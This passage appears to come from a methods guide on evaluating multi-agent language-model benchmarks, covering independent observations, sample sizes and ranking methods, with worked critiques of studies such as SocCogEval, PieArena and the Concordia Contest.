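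Scenarios need version numbers too. The experiments with bullets and prose suggest that even correcting a typo in a persona could affect results. The safest rule is to give the benchmark a new version number whenever any text, code or model changes, and not to put scores from different versions in one table without first checking that they are comparable.

An anchor agent, which takes part in both editions of a benchmark without changing, helps show whether the difficulty has changed. Suppose an anchor scores 0.50 in the first edition and 0.58 in the second. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the second edition is probably easier, and a new agent's 0.65 in that edition is not clearly better than an old agent's 0.60 in the first. Subtracting 0.08 from the new score would be a rough correction, but it assumes that the change helped every agent equally. Using several anchors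 with different styles makes that assumption easier to test.

Zhang and colleagues use anchors within a single study, as fixed opponents for the systems they compare. They also ran three players without a language model. One moves at random, one follows simple rules and one searches through possible moves. Each faced the same opponents in the same seats and starting positions. On average, they finished ahead of 0.8%, 10.0% and 44.6% of their opponents, respectively. Such players make good anchors for games because no company can retire or update them.

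A single anchor isn't enough, though. The search program beat 83.3% of its opponents in Brass: Birmingham and none in Wingspan, and each figure comes from only six matches. A conversational benchmark also needs anchors that can talk, which means agents running on a stored open model.

Rerunning old agents is more reliable than correcting their old scores. The team should alternate between old and new agents during the same period, so that a silent change to the judge halfway through affects both. If the team ran all the old agents in May and all the new ones in June, a change to the judge between the two runs could again be mistaken for a difference between the agents.

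Whether to keep the same background population is a harder decision. Players built on a 2024 model may become easy to exploit, and developers will learn how they behave, which makes the test less relevant. Replacing them keeps the test relevant, but new scores can then no longer be compared with old ones. There seems to be little published work on how quickly such populations become outdated.

For one edition, designers can run both populations with both generations of agents. The scores below are hypothetical:

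| | 2024 population | 2026 population |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 agent | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2026 agent | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The newer agent scores 0.20 higher than the older one with the old partners and 0.15 higher with the new ones. If the designers had published only each agent's score with the partners of its own year, 0.50 and 0.55, readers would have concluded that little had changed.

### A record sheet for repeating the test

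Another team can repeat a test only if it knows all these conditions. The sheet below uses the two-player prisoner's dilemma from Ye and colleagues' October study as an example. Top-p, one of the sampling settings, limits the model's choice to the most probable tokens.

| Item | What to record | Entry for the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, dates of the runs, and fingerprint if available | gpt-5.2 (a dated version would be safer) |
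| Scaffold | Code, release number, tools and any tuning | Public code; one call per agent per round |
| Prompts and personas | Full text, including layout | Printed in full, in three formats |
| Message format | Required format, retries and treatment of unreadable replies | JSON, a structured text format; one retry, then defection |
| Memory | What history the agent sees, and in what form | Earlier rounds, as a table or a narrative |
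| Turn order | Who acts when, and how the code decides | Simultaneous moves; prompts sent in random order |
| Budgets | Limits on calls, tokens and time | Ten rounds, with one decision per agent in each |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p and seeds | Temperature 0.3, top-p 0.95 |
| Scenario | Version, rules, payoffs and starting state | Payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, as described above |
| Other agents | Their models, prompts and versions | A copy of the same agent |
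| Game master and judge | Their models, prompts and versions, or the scoring code | No model; code calculates the payoffs |
| Runs | Number planned, completed and excluded | 30 per condition, with matched seeds |
| Saved output | Every prompt and raw reply, with the resulting action | One row per decision, including unreadable replies |

The team should fill in the sheet before the first run and log any later change with its date. It can then ask a colleague who didn't build the benchmark to run one scenario from the sheet, and add the answers to any questions the colleague has to ask.

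## Repeating runs and counting independent observations

Suppose a team runs its apple market ten times with eight merchants each and records 80 profits. Merchants in the same run meet the same buyers and hear each other's offers, so the team has fewer than 80 independent observations of how well the agents bargain. If one merchant happens to halve its price early, the others may follow, and a single chance event then lowers eight profits.

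Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, describes a researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different speeds in one metre and ten metres of water. The researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significant difference between the two sets of bags shows only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies and found pseudoreplication in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

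Each run of a simulation counts as one independent observation, however many agents take part. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reducing each run to one number, such as the average profit of its merchants, and calculating all statistics from those numbers. In the Concordia Contest's resident role, for example, several copies of the focal agent play in the same run, so their scores together make one observation.

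The right unit of observation also depends on the claim. Ten runs of one fruit market show how an agent does in that market, but a claim about haggling in general needs several markets, each counted as one observation. Ye and colleagues correctly used the run as their unit, but every run with a bulleted persona used the same one, so more runs would not have shown how agents with other bulleted personas behave.

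### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, written r, measures how alike the members of a group are. Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, explain it with seminar groups whose students take an exam:

r = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

If r is 1, all the students in a group get the same mark, and if r is 0, knowing one student's mark doesn't help predict a classmate's.

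Correlation makes a group's average less precise. If m observations each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

Without correlation, the variance of the mean would be σ²/m. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the design effect. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the effective number of independent observations. For the ten markets with r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1, so the 80 merchants are equivalent to about 26 independent observations. Using 80 instead would make the margin of error little more than half as wide as it should be.

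Adding merchants to each market helps much less than adding markets:

| Runs | Agents per run | Agents in total | Independent observations, if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 26 |
| 10 | 16 | 160 | 29 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 42 |
| 20 | 8 | 160 | 52 |

If the correlation between agents in the same run is 0.3, ten runs cannot provide the equivalent of more than 10/0.3, or about 33, independent observations, however many agents take part. Even small correlations matter when groups are large. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the example of groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.05, which nearly doubles the required sample.

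The correlation can also be negative. If two merchants divide a fixed sum, one's gain is the other's loss, so their average profit is the same in every run however well either bargains. In that case, the team should compare the focal agent's own profit between runs.

Agents in a discussion can become so alike that a whole group provides little more than one independent observation. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had groups of 25 agents discuss contested topics such as abortion and immigration for ten rounds, using three small open models. The two sides started equal in number. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that held an opinion ended on the same side, and in 21 of those all 25 gave the same extreme answer. About two-thirds of the total loss of variety occurred by the second round, so even a short exchange can make agents dependent.

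When the same agents ran alone and saw only their own earlier replies, the variance of their opinions still fell by 44% on average, so discussion did not cause all of the similarity. Copies of one model can shift towards the same opinion without interacting, and more runs on that model will reproduce that shift. Supporting a claim about language models in general therefore requires several models as well as several runs.

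Repeated runs of the same setup also often ended differently. Fadel and colleagues ran each combination of model, topic and network three times, and in only 8 of 36 combinations did all three runs end in the same type of final state, such as full consensus or lasting disagreement. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times for this reason. Chance events early in a simulation can change its later course, so researchers should report the spread between runs as a finding, along with the average.

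### SocCogEval

SocCogEval, published in November 2026, directly tests how conversation affects identical agents. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave eight copies of Qwen3-122B-FP8 the same instructions and settings, varying only a private brief. In the Greenfield scenario, the copies sit on a committee that divides a $10 million community grant. Half have a brief that favours education, and the other half have one that favours wellbeing and green spaces. In the Riverton scenario, they divide a company's $5 million budget for adapting to AI.

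In the conversation condition, the eight agents form two separate groups of four and talk in pairs for 30 rounds, with six turns per conversation. In the brief-only condition, they get the same briefs but never talk. In the third condition, each agent writes privately instead of talking. It reasons about the budget, reconsiders and reflects in every round, with the same number of model calls as in the conversation condition.

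Before and after, every agent answers the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire that has nothing to do with budgets. The answers, from 1 to 5, give scores for five traits. An agent's drift is the sum of its changes, ignoring their direction:

d = |change in trait 1| + … + |change in trait 5|

The drift can range from 0 to 20. Zheng and colleagues averaged it over the eight agents to get one number per run:

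| Condition | Runs per scenario | Average drift, Greenfield | Average drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and conversation | 8 | 1.680 | 1.625 |
| Brief and private writing | 5 | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Brief only | 5 | 0.763 | 0.713 |

Agents given only a brief also drifted, because the model's answers vary by chance. Conversation raised the drift by 0.917 in Greenfield and 0.912 in Riverton, or about 0.18 points per trait.

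The p-values come from an exact permutation test. If conversation made no difference, every way of assigning the labels "conversation" and "brief only" to the 13 run averages would be equally likely. There are 1,287 ways to label eight of the 13 as conversation runs, and the p-value is the share of them that give a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. In Greenfield, every conversation run drifted more than every brief-only run, and only the actual labelling gives a difference that large, so p = 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In Riverton, five labellings, including the actual one, give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so p = 5/1,287, or 0.0039.

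Zheng and colleagues also asked the questions again at temperature zero. The brief-only agents repeated their answers exactly, while the gap between the conditions grew to 1.227 and 1.094, so random variation in the answers can't explain the result.

The paper repeats the comparison on five more models, with three runs per condition and scenario. Averaged over the two scenarios, all five differences were positive, from +0.094 for GPT-4.1-mini to +3.125 for Qwen3-VL-32B. The paper gives a one-sided p of 0.031 for five positive results out of five, but a two-sided test would give 0.0625. The DeepSeek-V3 comparison is also doubtful because its two conditions used different model names.

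Larger tests, with eight conversation runs against five brief-only runs, gave a more mixed picture:

| Model | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.645 (p = 0.0008) | +1.289 (p = 0.0008) |
| Seed-2.0-mini | +0.631 (p = 0.0008) | +0.836 (p = 0.0008) |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.533 (p = 0.11) | +1.125 (p = 0.0008) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.112 (p = 0.11) | +0.003 (p = 1.00) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | +0.108 (p = 0.81) | +0.295 (p = 0.48) |

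GLM-4.7-Flash gave nearly random answers to the questionnaire even without conversation, so its row is uninformative. The effect is real for several models, but GPT-4.1-mini shows little sign of it.

### Three runs against three

With three runs per condition, no single model in the first replication could have produced a significant result in a two-sided exact test. Six run averages can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Even if all three conversation runs drift more than all three control runs, swapping the labels gives an equally large difference in the other direction. The test counts both splits, so the smallest possible p is 2/20, or 0.10.

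| Runs per condition | Possible labellings | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

Zheng and colleagues reached this limit when they switched off part of the agents' memory system. In Greenfield, the three conversation runs had drifts of 2.000, 2.250 and 3.188, compared with 0.938, 0.688 and 0.688 in runs with neither briefs nor conversation. The groups don't overlap at all, yet the exact p is 0.10. A test that treated the 48 agents as independent gave 0.00000006. (A t-test on the six run averages gives about 0.04, but it assumes that they follow a bell curve, which nobody can check with three runs.)

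### Did conversation make the agents dependent?

Much of the drift didn't require a partner. In the private-writing condition, writing alone raised drift by 0.688 in Greenfield and 0.713 in Riverton, which is 75% and 78% of the increase with conversation. Talking to others added another 0.230 in Greenfield (95% interval −0.028 to 0.484, p = 0.143) and 0.200 in Riverton (−0.100 to 0.514, p = 0.392). Neither difference is significant, but the intervals are wide enough that partners may have contributed nothing or about half of the total increase.

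The paper concludes that interaction drives the drift. This is true if "interaction" means the whole 30-round conversation, including all the text the agents produce, but the experiment hasn't shown that the other agents' influence matters.

A more basic problem is that the increases of 0.917 and 0.912 are changes in the average, which can't show that the agents lost their independence. If every student in a seminar gains five marks from an extra lesson, the average rises but the students' marks are no more alike than before. Conversely, a discussion could make all eight agents more cautious in one run and bolder in the next, which would make them strongly dependent without changing the overall average.

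Zheng and colleagues did measure the within-run correlation, in an appendix:

| Scenario | r with conversation | r with brief only |
|---|---|---|
| Greenfield | −0.079 | 0.129 |
| Riverton | 0.034 | 0.043 |

In both scenarios, the estimate is higher without conversation. According to the paper, treating the agents as independent would overstate the sample size by a factor of up to 1.91, but that figure comes from the Greenfield runs in which the agents never talked. On this measure, the data don't support the paper's title.

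They don't refute it either. Each estimate rests on only five or eight runs, and Dreyhaupt and colleagues warn that r is unreliable with so few groups. The drift score also ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether agents moved together or apart. And since the agents talked only within their groups of four, a correlation across all eight could miss similarities within each group. There is some evidence of such similarities in Greenfield. When agents described their views on the budget, the extra overlap in wording between members of the same group rose from 0.059 to 0.087 between rounds 5 and 30. It didn't rise with private writing.

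The advice to count runs is still sound, because it loses little precision even if the eight merchants in each market are independent. In that case, their average profit has an eighth of the variance of a single profit, so ten run averages contain nearly as much information as 80 profits. The margin of error would be about 14% wider. If the merchants are correlated, the run averages already reflect the correlation, so the team doesn't have to estimate r.

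### Giving both agents the same start

Some markets are easier than others, and this adds noise when two agents play in different ones. A team can reduce the noise by giving both agents the same starting conditions. If X is agent A's score and Y is agent B's, then

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if both agents tend to do well in the same markets. In this made-up example, each agent plays once in each of four markets:

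| Starting market | A's profit | B's profit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Average | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Variance | 30 | 18 | 6 |

The covariance is 21, so the variance of the difference is 30 + 18 − 42 = 6. If the agents had played in unrelated markets, the variance would have been 48, and the team would have needed eight times as many runs for the same precision. The team gets this benefit only if it analyses the differences, rather than comparing the two columns as if they were unrelated.

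Zhang and colleagues paired their board-game matches in this way and treated all the matches from one starting position as a single unit when calculating uncertainty.

Pairs have their own exact test. If the two agents are equally good, each difference could just as well have had the opposite sign, so n pairs have 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs. Six pairs that all favour one agent give a two-sided p-value of 2/64, or 0.031, while five pairs can't give one below 0.0625. Multiplying 2/64 by four, to correct for four comparisons, gives the p-value of 0.125 in Zhang and colleagues' Splendor result.

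Pairing works less well as the conversations diverge. If both agents' scores have the same variance and a correlation of c, then

Var(X − Y) = 2Var X × (1 − c)

A correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of runs needed by 90%, but a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by only 20%. Two merchants may start with the same apples and the same first customer, but their markets diverge once one refuses an offer that the other accepts.

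Even in simulations without language models, using the same random seed often doesn't make two runs comparable. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) explain why for disease models in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. Most of these programs take all their random numbers from a single sequence. If one simulation uses an extra number, every later number may serve a different purpose, so the draw that decides an infection in one simulation may decide a birth in the other. They instead give each type of decision its own sequence and match the draws by agent and time step.

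In a comparison of two HIV policies, this cut the number of simulations needed to estimate infections averted by a factor of 24 after 5 years and 2.3 after 20 years. After 50 years the factor was only 1.4, because by then the policy had affected most of the simulated population. A simulated market can use the same method for anything that ordinary code decides, such as which customer arrives next, but the benefit is likely to shrink in long runs.

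Evaluators can also use the same random numbers to select each model's words. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, did this on question benchmarks such as GSM8K and needed up to 75% fewer samples. They expect the method to help most with similar models, such as two versions of the same one. It requires control over how the models generate text and, in its basic form, models that share a vocabulary. There seems to be no published test of it on long conversations between agents, where the same random number would soon be selecting words in a different sentence for each model.

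A simpler option is to generate the opening once and branch from it. Fadel and colleagues generated the first round of each discussion once and used it for both the group run and the solo run, so any difference between the two had to arise in the second round or later. A market simulation could branch just before the focal agent's first offer. Branches from the same opening share its random variation, so a team still needs many different openings.

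### Choosing the number of runs from a pilot

1. **Choose the unit.** For a claim about one scenario this is normally the run, or a pair of runs with the same start.
2. **Choose the smallest difference that would matter, d.** The difference found in the pilot is a bad choice because it is noisy and may shrink later, as an effect in the hotel-market study discussed below did.
3. **Run a pilot.** Eight pairs are a reasonable start. Reduce each run to one score, take the difference within each pair, and calculate the variance of the differences, s².
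4. **Calculate the number of pairs:**

   n = 7.85 × s² / d²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d at the 5% level. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the two-sided 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. For unpaired runs, the sum of the two agents' variances replaces s², and n is the number of runs per agent.
5. **Allow for error in the pilot.** With eight pairs, if the differences roughly follow a bell curve, there is about a one in five chance that the true variance is more than 1.8 times the estimate. A cautious team multiplies n by 1.8.
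6. **Fix the number before the main runs.** Check that it is large enough for an exact test, and decide in advance how to treat runs that crash. Stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 produces too many false positives.

Suppose eight pilot pairs give a variance of 12, and a difference of less than two coins wouldn't matter. Then n is 7.85 × 12/4, which rounds up to 24 pairs, and the cautious version gives 43. To detect a difference of one coin, the team would need four times as many pairs.

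Published estimates of how many runs are needed vary widely. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured a typical standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting 1 point takes about 36. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) looked at methods for improving agents automatically, where the median difference reported in nine papers was 3.4 points. Detecting a difference of that size would take 5 to 23 runs per method, depending on the benchmark, and detecting a difference of 1.2 points would take 33 to 181.

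SocCogEval's published run averages can serve as a pilot for the question it left open, whether talking to others adds anything to writing alone. Suppose an addition of 0.23 would matter, which is about a quarter of the total increase. In Greenfield, the variances are 0.050 with conversation and 0.073 with private writing, so

n = 7.85 × (0.050 + 0.073) / 0.23² ≈ 18.3

That means 19 runs per condition, or 33 for Riverton, because its conversation runs varied more. Zheng and colleagues had eight conversation runs and five private-writing runs in each scenario, so they would probably have missed an effect of this size.

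## Turning scores into rankings

The Concordia Contest scored its agents on fruit sales, strikes and village alliances. Because a merchant's coins can't simply be added to a village's votes, the organisers had to make the scores comparable before ranking the agents. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and they don't all produce the same ranking.

### Rescaling the scores

Smith and colleagues did this by rescaling each score between the scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum, as described earlier. This removes the units, but the choice of extremes still affects how much each scenario counts. In this made-up example, two agents play four scenarios:

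| Scenario | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Fourth | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.56 |

B has the higher average, although A did better in three of the four scenarios. Suppose the designers realise that a perfect agent could in theory earn twice as much in the fourth scenario, and they double its maximum. The scores there fall to 0.20 for A and 0.45 for B, the averages become 0.46 and 0.45, and A takes the lead even though neither agent's behaviour has changed.

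Replacing minus infinity with the minimum also put outcomes that the scoring had treated as infinitely bad level with the worst ordinary result.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, used a scale that doesn't depend on theoretical extremes. Their benchmark has language models negotiate in exercises adapted from business school courses. It compares each side's result with what that side would get by walking away:

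share of i = (uᵢ − bᵢ) / [(uᵢ − bᵢ) + (uⱼ − bⱼ)]

where u is the value of the deal to a negotiator and b is the value of its best alternative. If a seller would accept one coin for an apple and the buyer would pay three, there are two coins of surplus to divide. A price of 2.5 coins gives the seller 75% of it.

This scale ignores the size of the surplus. A seller who gets 75% of two coins scores higher than one who gets 50% of ten. That is reasonable in a test of hard bargaining but would be a poor choice for the contest, which was meant to reward mutual gains.

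### Elo and Bradley-Terry

Elo ratings, the contest's main method, avoid rescaling because they use only who did better. The entrants didn't meet each other in the main evaluation, so one could "beat" another only by scoring higher under the same conditions. The predicted probability that agent i beats agent j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

where r is an agent's rating. In the main evaluation, MegaMind was 111 points ahead of the baseline. Since 10^(−111/400) is about 0.53, MegaMind should do better than the baseline in 1/1.53, or 65%, of comparisons. Its 11-point lead over the second-placed agent corresponds to less than 52%.

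The classic version of Elo updates the ratings after each match:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. Because ratings change after each match, the order of the matches matters. Suppose two agents start at 1500, K is 32, and they play each other twice, winning once each. The winner of the first match rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. After the second match, the first winner has about 1499 and the other agent about 1501. The agent that won last is ahead, although their records are identical.

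The Bradley-Terry model uses the same formula for P but fits all the matches at once. It chooses the ratings that maximise

L = Σ wᵢⱼ log P(i beats j)

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, and a draw counts as half a win for each. With only two agents, one of which wins 70% of the matches, the best-fitting gap is 400 × log₁₀(0.7/0.3), or 147 points.

Bradley-Terry rewards agents for the total number of games they win, not the number of opponents they beat. In Ananda Kumar's Exploding Kittens playoff, one agent came second of 20 by this method although it had beaten only eight of its 19 opponents. It won 64.6% of games on average against those eight and 46.1% against the other eleven. It came ninth when agents were ranked by opponents beaten. Someone choosing an agent to play against weak opponents should still prefer it to most of the agents that finished above it in that ranking.

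### Keeping the size of the result

Bradley-Terry treats a negotiator who gets 51% of the surplus the same as one who gets 90%. Zhu and colleagues kept the difference by modelling the share itself. They assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with an average μ given by

log(μ / (1 − μ)) = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + γx + φₛ

Here θ is a model's skill, γ is the effect of speaking first, and φₛ is the advantage of one role over the other in scenario s. The variable x is 1 if model i speaks first and −1 if it speaks second.

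The corrections matter a lot. In a scenario where a homeowner and a contractor haggle over a price, φ was 0.470, so a model in the favoured role would get about 62% of the surplus against an equally skilled opponent, ignoring who speaks first. The skill gap between the best and worst of the 13 models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, was 0.579. That gap corresponds to a 64% share, hardly more than the 62% from having the better role. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage.

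Zhu and colleagues compared five methods by how well they predicted negotiations left out of the fitting:

| Method | Average error in predicted share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Elo, updated after each negotiation | 16.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, using only wins and losses | 16.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, converted to shares | 15.6 |
| Beta model without the corrections | 15.9 |
| Full beta model | 13.8 |

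The beta model without corrections did no better than Bradley-Terry after conversion to shares, so the improvement seems to come from correcting for role and speaking order rather than from keeping the size of each result. A team with a simpler rating method could probably get much of the benefit by adding the same corrections. Each model met each opponent equally often in both roles, which stops an easy role from favouring one model. The corrections would affect the ranking more in a less balanced tournament.

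The full model also estimates how noisy each scenario is. Around an even split, results typically varied by about 28 percentage points in the job negotiation and 14 in the price haggling, so one job negotiation counts for less in the ratings. This may be why Gemini 3 Pro had the third-highest average share but only the seventh-highest rating. It came second in the job negotiation and tenth in a licensing scenario with much less noise. Giving noisy scenarios less weight makes sense if all the scenarios measure one skill, but a company that wants to negotiate job offers would prefer the job result on its own.

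A failed negotiation creates no surplus, so it has no share to model. Zhu and colleagues separately report how often each model reached a deal, which ranged from 78.9% to 96.5%. Readers need both the share and the deal rate, since an agent could get large shares by driving away everyone who resists.

### Circles and copies

All these ratings assume that agents can be ranked on a single scale of strength. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Every agent wins half its games, so all three get the same rating, which predicts an even match between any two of them.

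The tie breaks if someone enters an exact copy of B:

| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against the copy of B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 70% | 30% | 56.7% |
| B | 30% | – | 50% | 70% | 50.0% |
| Copy of B | 30% | 50% | – | 70% | 50.0% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 30% | – | 43.3% |

A now leads because it usually beats two opponents, and C comes last because it usually loses to two. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these results puts A about 70 points above C. This predicts that A will win 60% of their games, but it wins only 30%.

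Adding copies of an agent can distort ratings even when the agents don't beat each other in a circle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023), A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

The contest's rules disqualified people who submitted several entries or entries that overlapped significantly, which guards against deliberate copies. Near-copies are harder to avoid in a benchmark that tests several versions of one model. For example, nine of the 20 agents in Ananda Kumar's playoff came from a single training recipe, and an agent that does well against one of them may do well against them all.

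### Scenarios as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each scenario as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, and then combining the ballots with a voting rule. This needs no common scale, because a ballot contains only an order. The basic quantity is the margin between two agents:

δ(x, y) = N(x, y) − N(y, x)

where N(x, y) is the number of scenarios in which x did better than y. An agent with a positive margin over every other agent is a Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician.

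Copeland's method gives an agent one point for each opponent it beats by this measure and half a point for each tie. It is easy to explain, but adding a copy of an agent can still change the ranking. In the example above, A, B and C each have one point before the copy enters. Afterwards, A has two, B and its copy have 1.5 each, and C has one.

Ranked Pairs goes through the head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest, accepting each one unless it would complete a cycle with results already accepted. Lanctot and colleagues list it among the rules that no one can manipulate by adding copies.

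Maximal lotteries assign each agent a probability. They choose the probabilities p so that no other set of probabilities q would win against them on average:

Σ p(x) δ(x, y) q(y) ≥ 0 for every q

If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 1. In the circle, A, B and C get a third each. When the copy of B enters, it shares B's third with B, while A and C keep a third each. To produce a full ranking, the iterative version removes the winners and repeats the calculation with the remaining agents. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), maximal lotteries were the first method shown to be unaffected by both copies and irrelevant alternatives. Being unaffected by irrelevant alternatives means that the order of two agents doesn't depend on a third agent's results.

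Voting also has a drawback, because a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.5. When agents are close, luck can decide many of the votes. Designers still have to decide how many votes each kind of situation gets. If five of 14 scenarios involve haggling, good hagglers have an advantage under any of these rules.

### The contest's main evaluation under five methods

Smith and colleagues ranked all 26 agents, including the baseline, by Elo and four alternatives. One alternative, the experimental "Evaluation without Aggregation", uses a separate maximal-lotteries election for each run instead of first combining the runs of a task. The table shows the eight agents that placed in the top six by at least one method, with = for ties.

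| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Without aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= |
| fluffy_fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= |
| larg_best_option_agent | 6 | 7 | 7= | 4 | 6 |
| xaurish_v2v_agent | 7 | 3 | 2= | 6= | 9 |
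| BIGAINLCo_synthetic_tom | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6= | 2= |

MegaMind had 25 Copeland points out of a possible 25, which means it beat every other agent head to head.

The choice of method mattered more for taehun_cgcal, the eventual winner. It reached the final because it ranked in the top five by Elo. It would also have qualified by maximal lotteries or Copeland, but not by Ranked Pairs or without aggregation. Smith and colleagues write that this agent was never in the top five during the evaluation, but it ranks in the top five by three of the five methods in their tables. Another agent, xaurish_v2v_agent, missed the final but would have qualified by maximal lotteries or Copeland.

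Smith and colleagues don't explain why taehun_cgcal fell to 13th when each run was counted separately. It may have won some runs by wide margins and lost many narrowly, which would help it when scores are averaged first. The results of individual runs would show whether it did.

Maximal lottery scores contain more information than the places. SSCT_super_agent, xaurish_v2v_agent and taehun_cgcal scored 17.43, 17.31 and 17.25. The shared 17 means that they were removed in the same round, and the decimals are their probabilities in that round's lottery. Three unequal probabilities like these arise when agents beat each other in a circle, so calling these agents second, third and fourth is misleading. Two more such circles occurred lower down, and one of them lifted JAG_Omniscient_Observer_Agent to 12th place, although it had only eight Copeland points.

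The Ranked Pairs column is doubtful. An agent that beats all the others must come first alone under that rule, but the published table has MegaMind tied with SSCT_super_agent. The scores in that table also add up to 325, the total Copeland's method always gives 26 agents. The table may therefore contain Copeland points calculated from differently grouped results. Until someone reruns the public code, taehun_cgcal's eighth place is weak evidence of how Ranked Pairs would rank the agents.

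### Showing how uncertain a rank is

In the contest, only five agents did significantly better than the baseline in a regression that allowed for differences between scenarios, and most were either similar to it or significantly worse. Numbering the agents from 1 to 26 makes every place look equally reliable. Grouping them as better than, similar to or worse than the baseline would have given readers a more accurate picture.

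Teams usually calculate a ranking's uncertainty with the bootstrap. The team draws a new set of runs at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and computes the ranking again. After repeating this several thousand times, it can report the range of places that each agent occupied in 95% of the repetitions, such as "3rd (1st to 7th)". It should draw whole runs, and also whole scenarios if the ranking is meant to apply to new scenarios.

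In Zhang and colleagues' board-game study, GPT-5.6-Sol finished ahead of 75.6% of its opponents with one scaffold and 75.4% with another. The researchers resampled whole matches and got a 95% interval for the difference of −8.6 to 9.3 percentage points, which gives no reason to rank either scaffold above the other.

Intervals around ratings need careful interpretation because Bradley-Terry determines only the differences between ratings. PieArena fixes Gemini 2.5 Flash at zero, so that model's interval has no width, even though its skill isn't known exactly. Comparing two other models requires the interval for the difference between them. In PieArena's overall ranking without extra scaffolding, the models in third to eighth place are within 0.052 of each other in skill, or about one percentage point of the surplus. Each of them except Gemini 2.5 Flash has an interval of roughly 0.09 on either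 side, so it would be better to list all six as tied.

Another check is to look for the few results that first place depends on. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied this check to Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Removing 0.003% of the votes, equivalent to one or two in 50,000, was enough to change the leader. They searched for the most damaging votes to remove, so random losses would rarely have this effect. A benchmark with 14 scenarios is small enough for the team to leave out each scenario in turn and report how often the leader changes.

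### One ranking, several or a profile

A contest with a prize needs one ranking. The organisers should choose the rule before they see any scores, because choosing it afterwards also means choosing the winner. For a contest about cooperation in varied situations, maximal lotteries are a good default because they need no common scale and copies don't affect them. If the size of each result matters and one scale fits all the scenarios, a rating based on shares is better.

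Outside a contest, a team can calculate several rankings from the same runs with little extra work. If the methods agree, one table and a sentence noting the agreement are enough. If they disagree, the team should publish all the rankings and explain which agents change rank and why.

A profile, which gives separate results for each kind of situation, is more useful to readers who know what they want an agent for. In PieArena, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked eighth overall, but it came first in negotiations over several issues and 11th in haggling over a price. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split in GPT-5.6-Terra. It finished ahead of 50.2% of its opponents on average, but the figure was 75.0% across three of the games and 36.8% across three others.

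An overall ranking can still help predict how systems will compare on a new game. When Zhang and colleagues ranked 12 systems on nine games, the ranking matched the order of 83.9% of pairs in the tenth. This is useful to someone who can't test the agents on their own task, although about one pair in six was in the wrong order.

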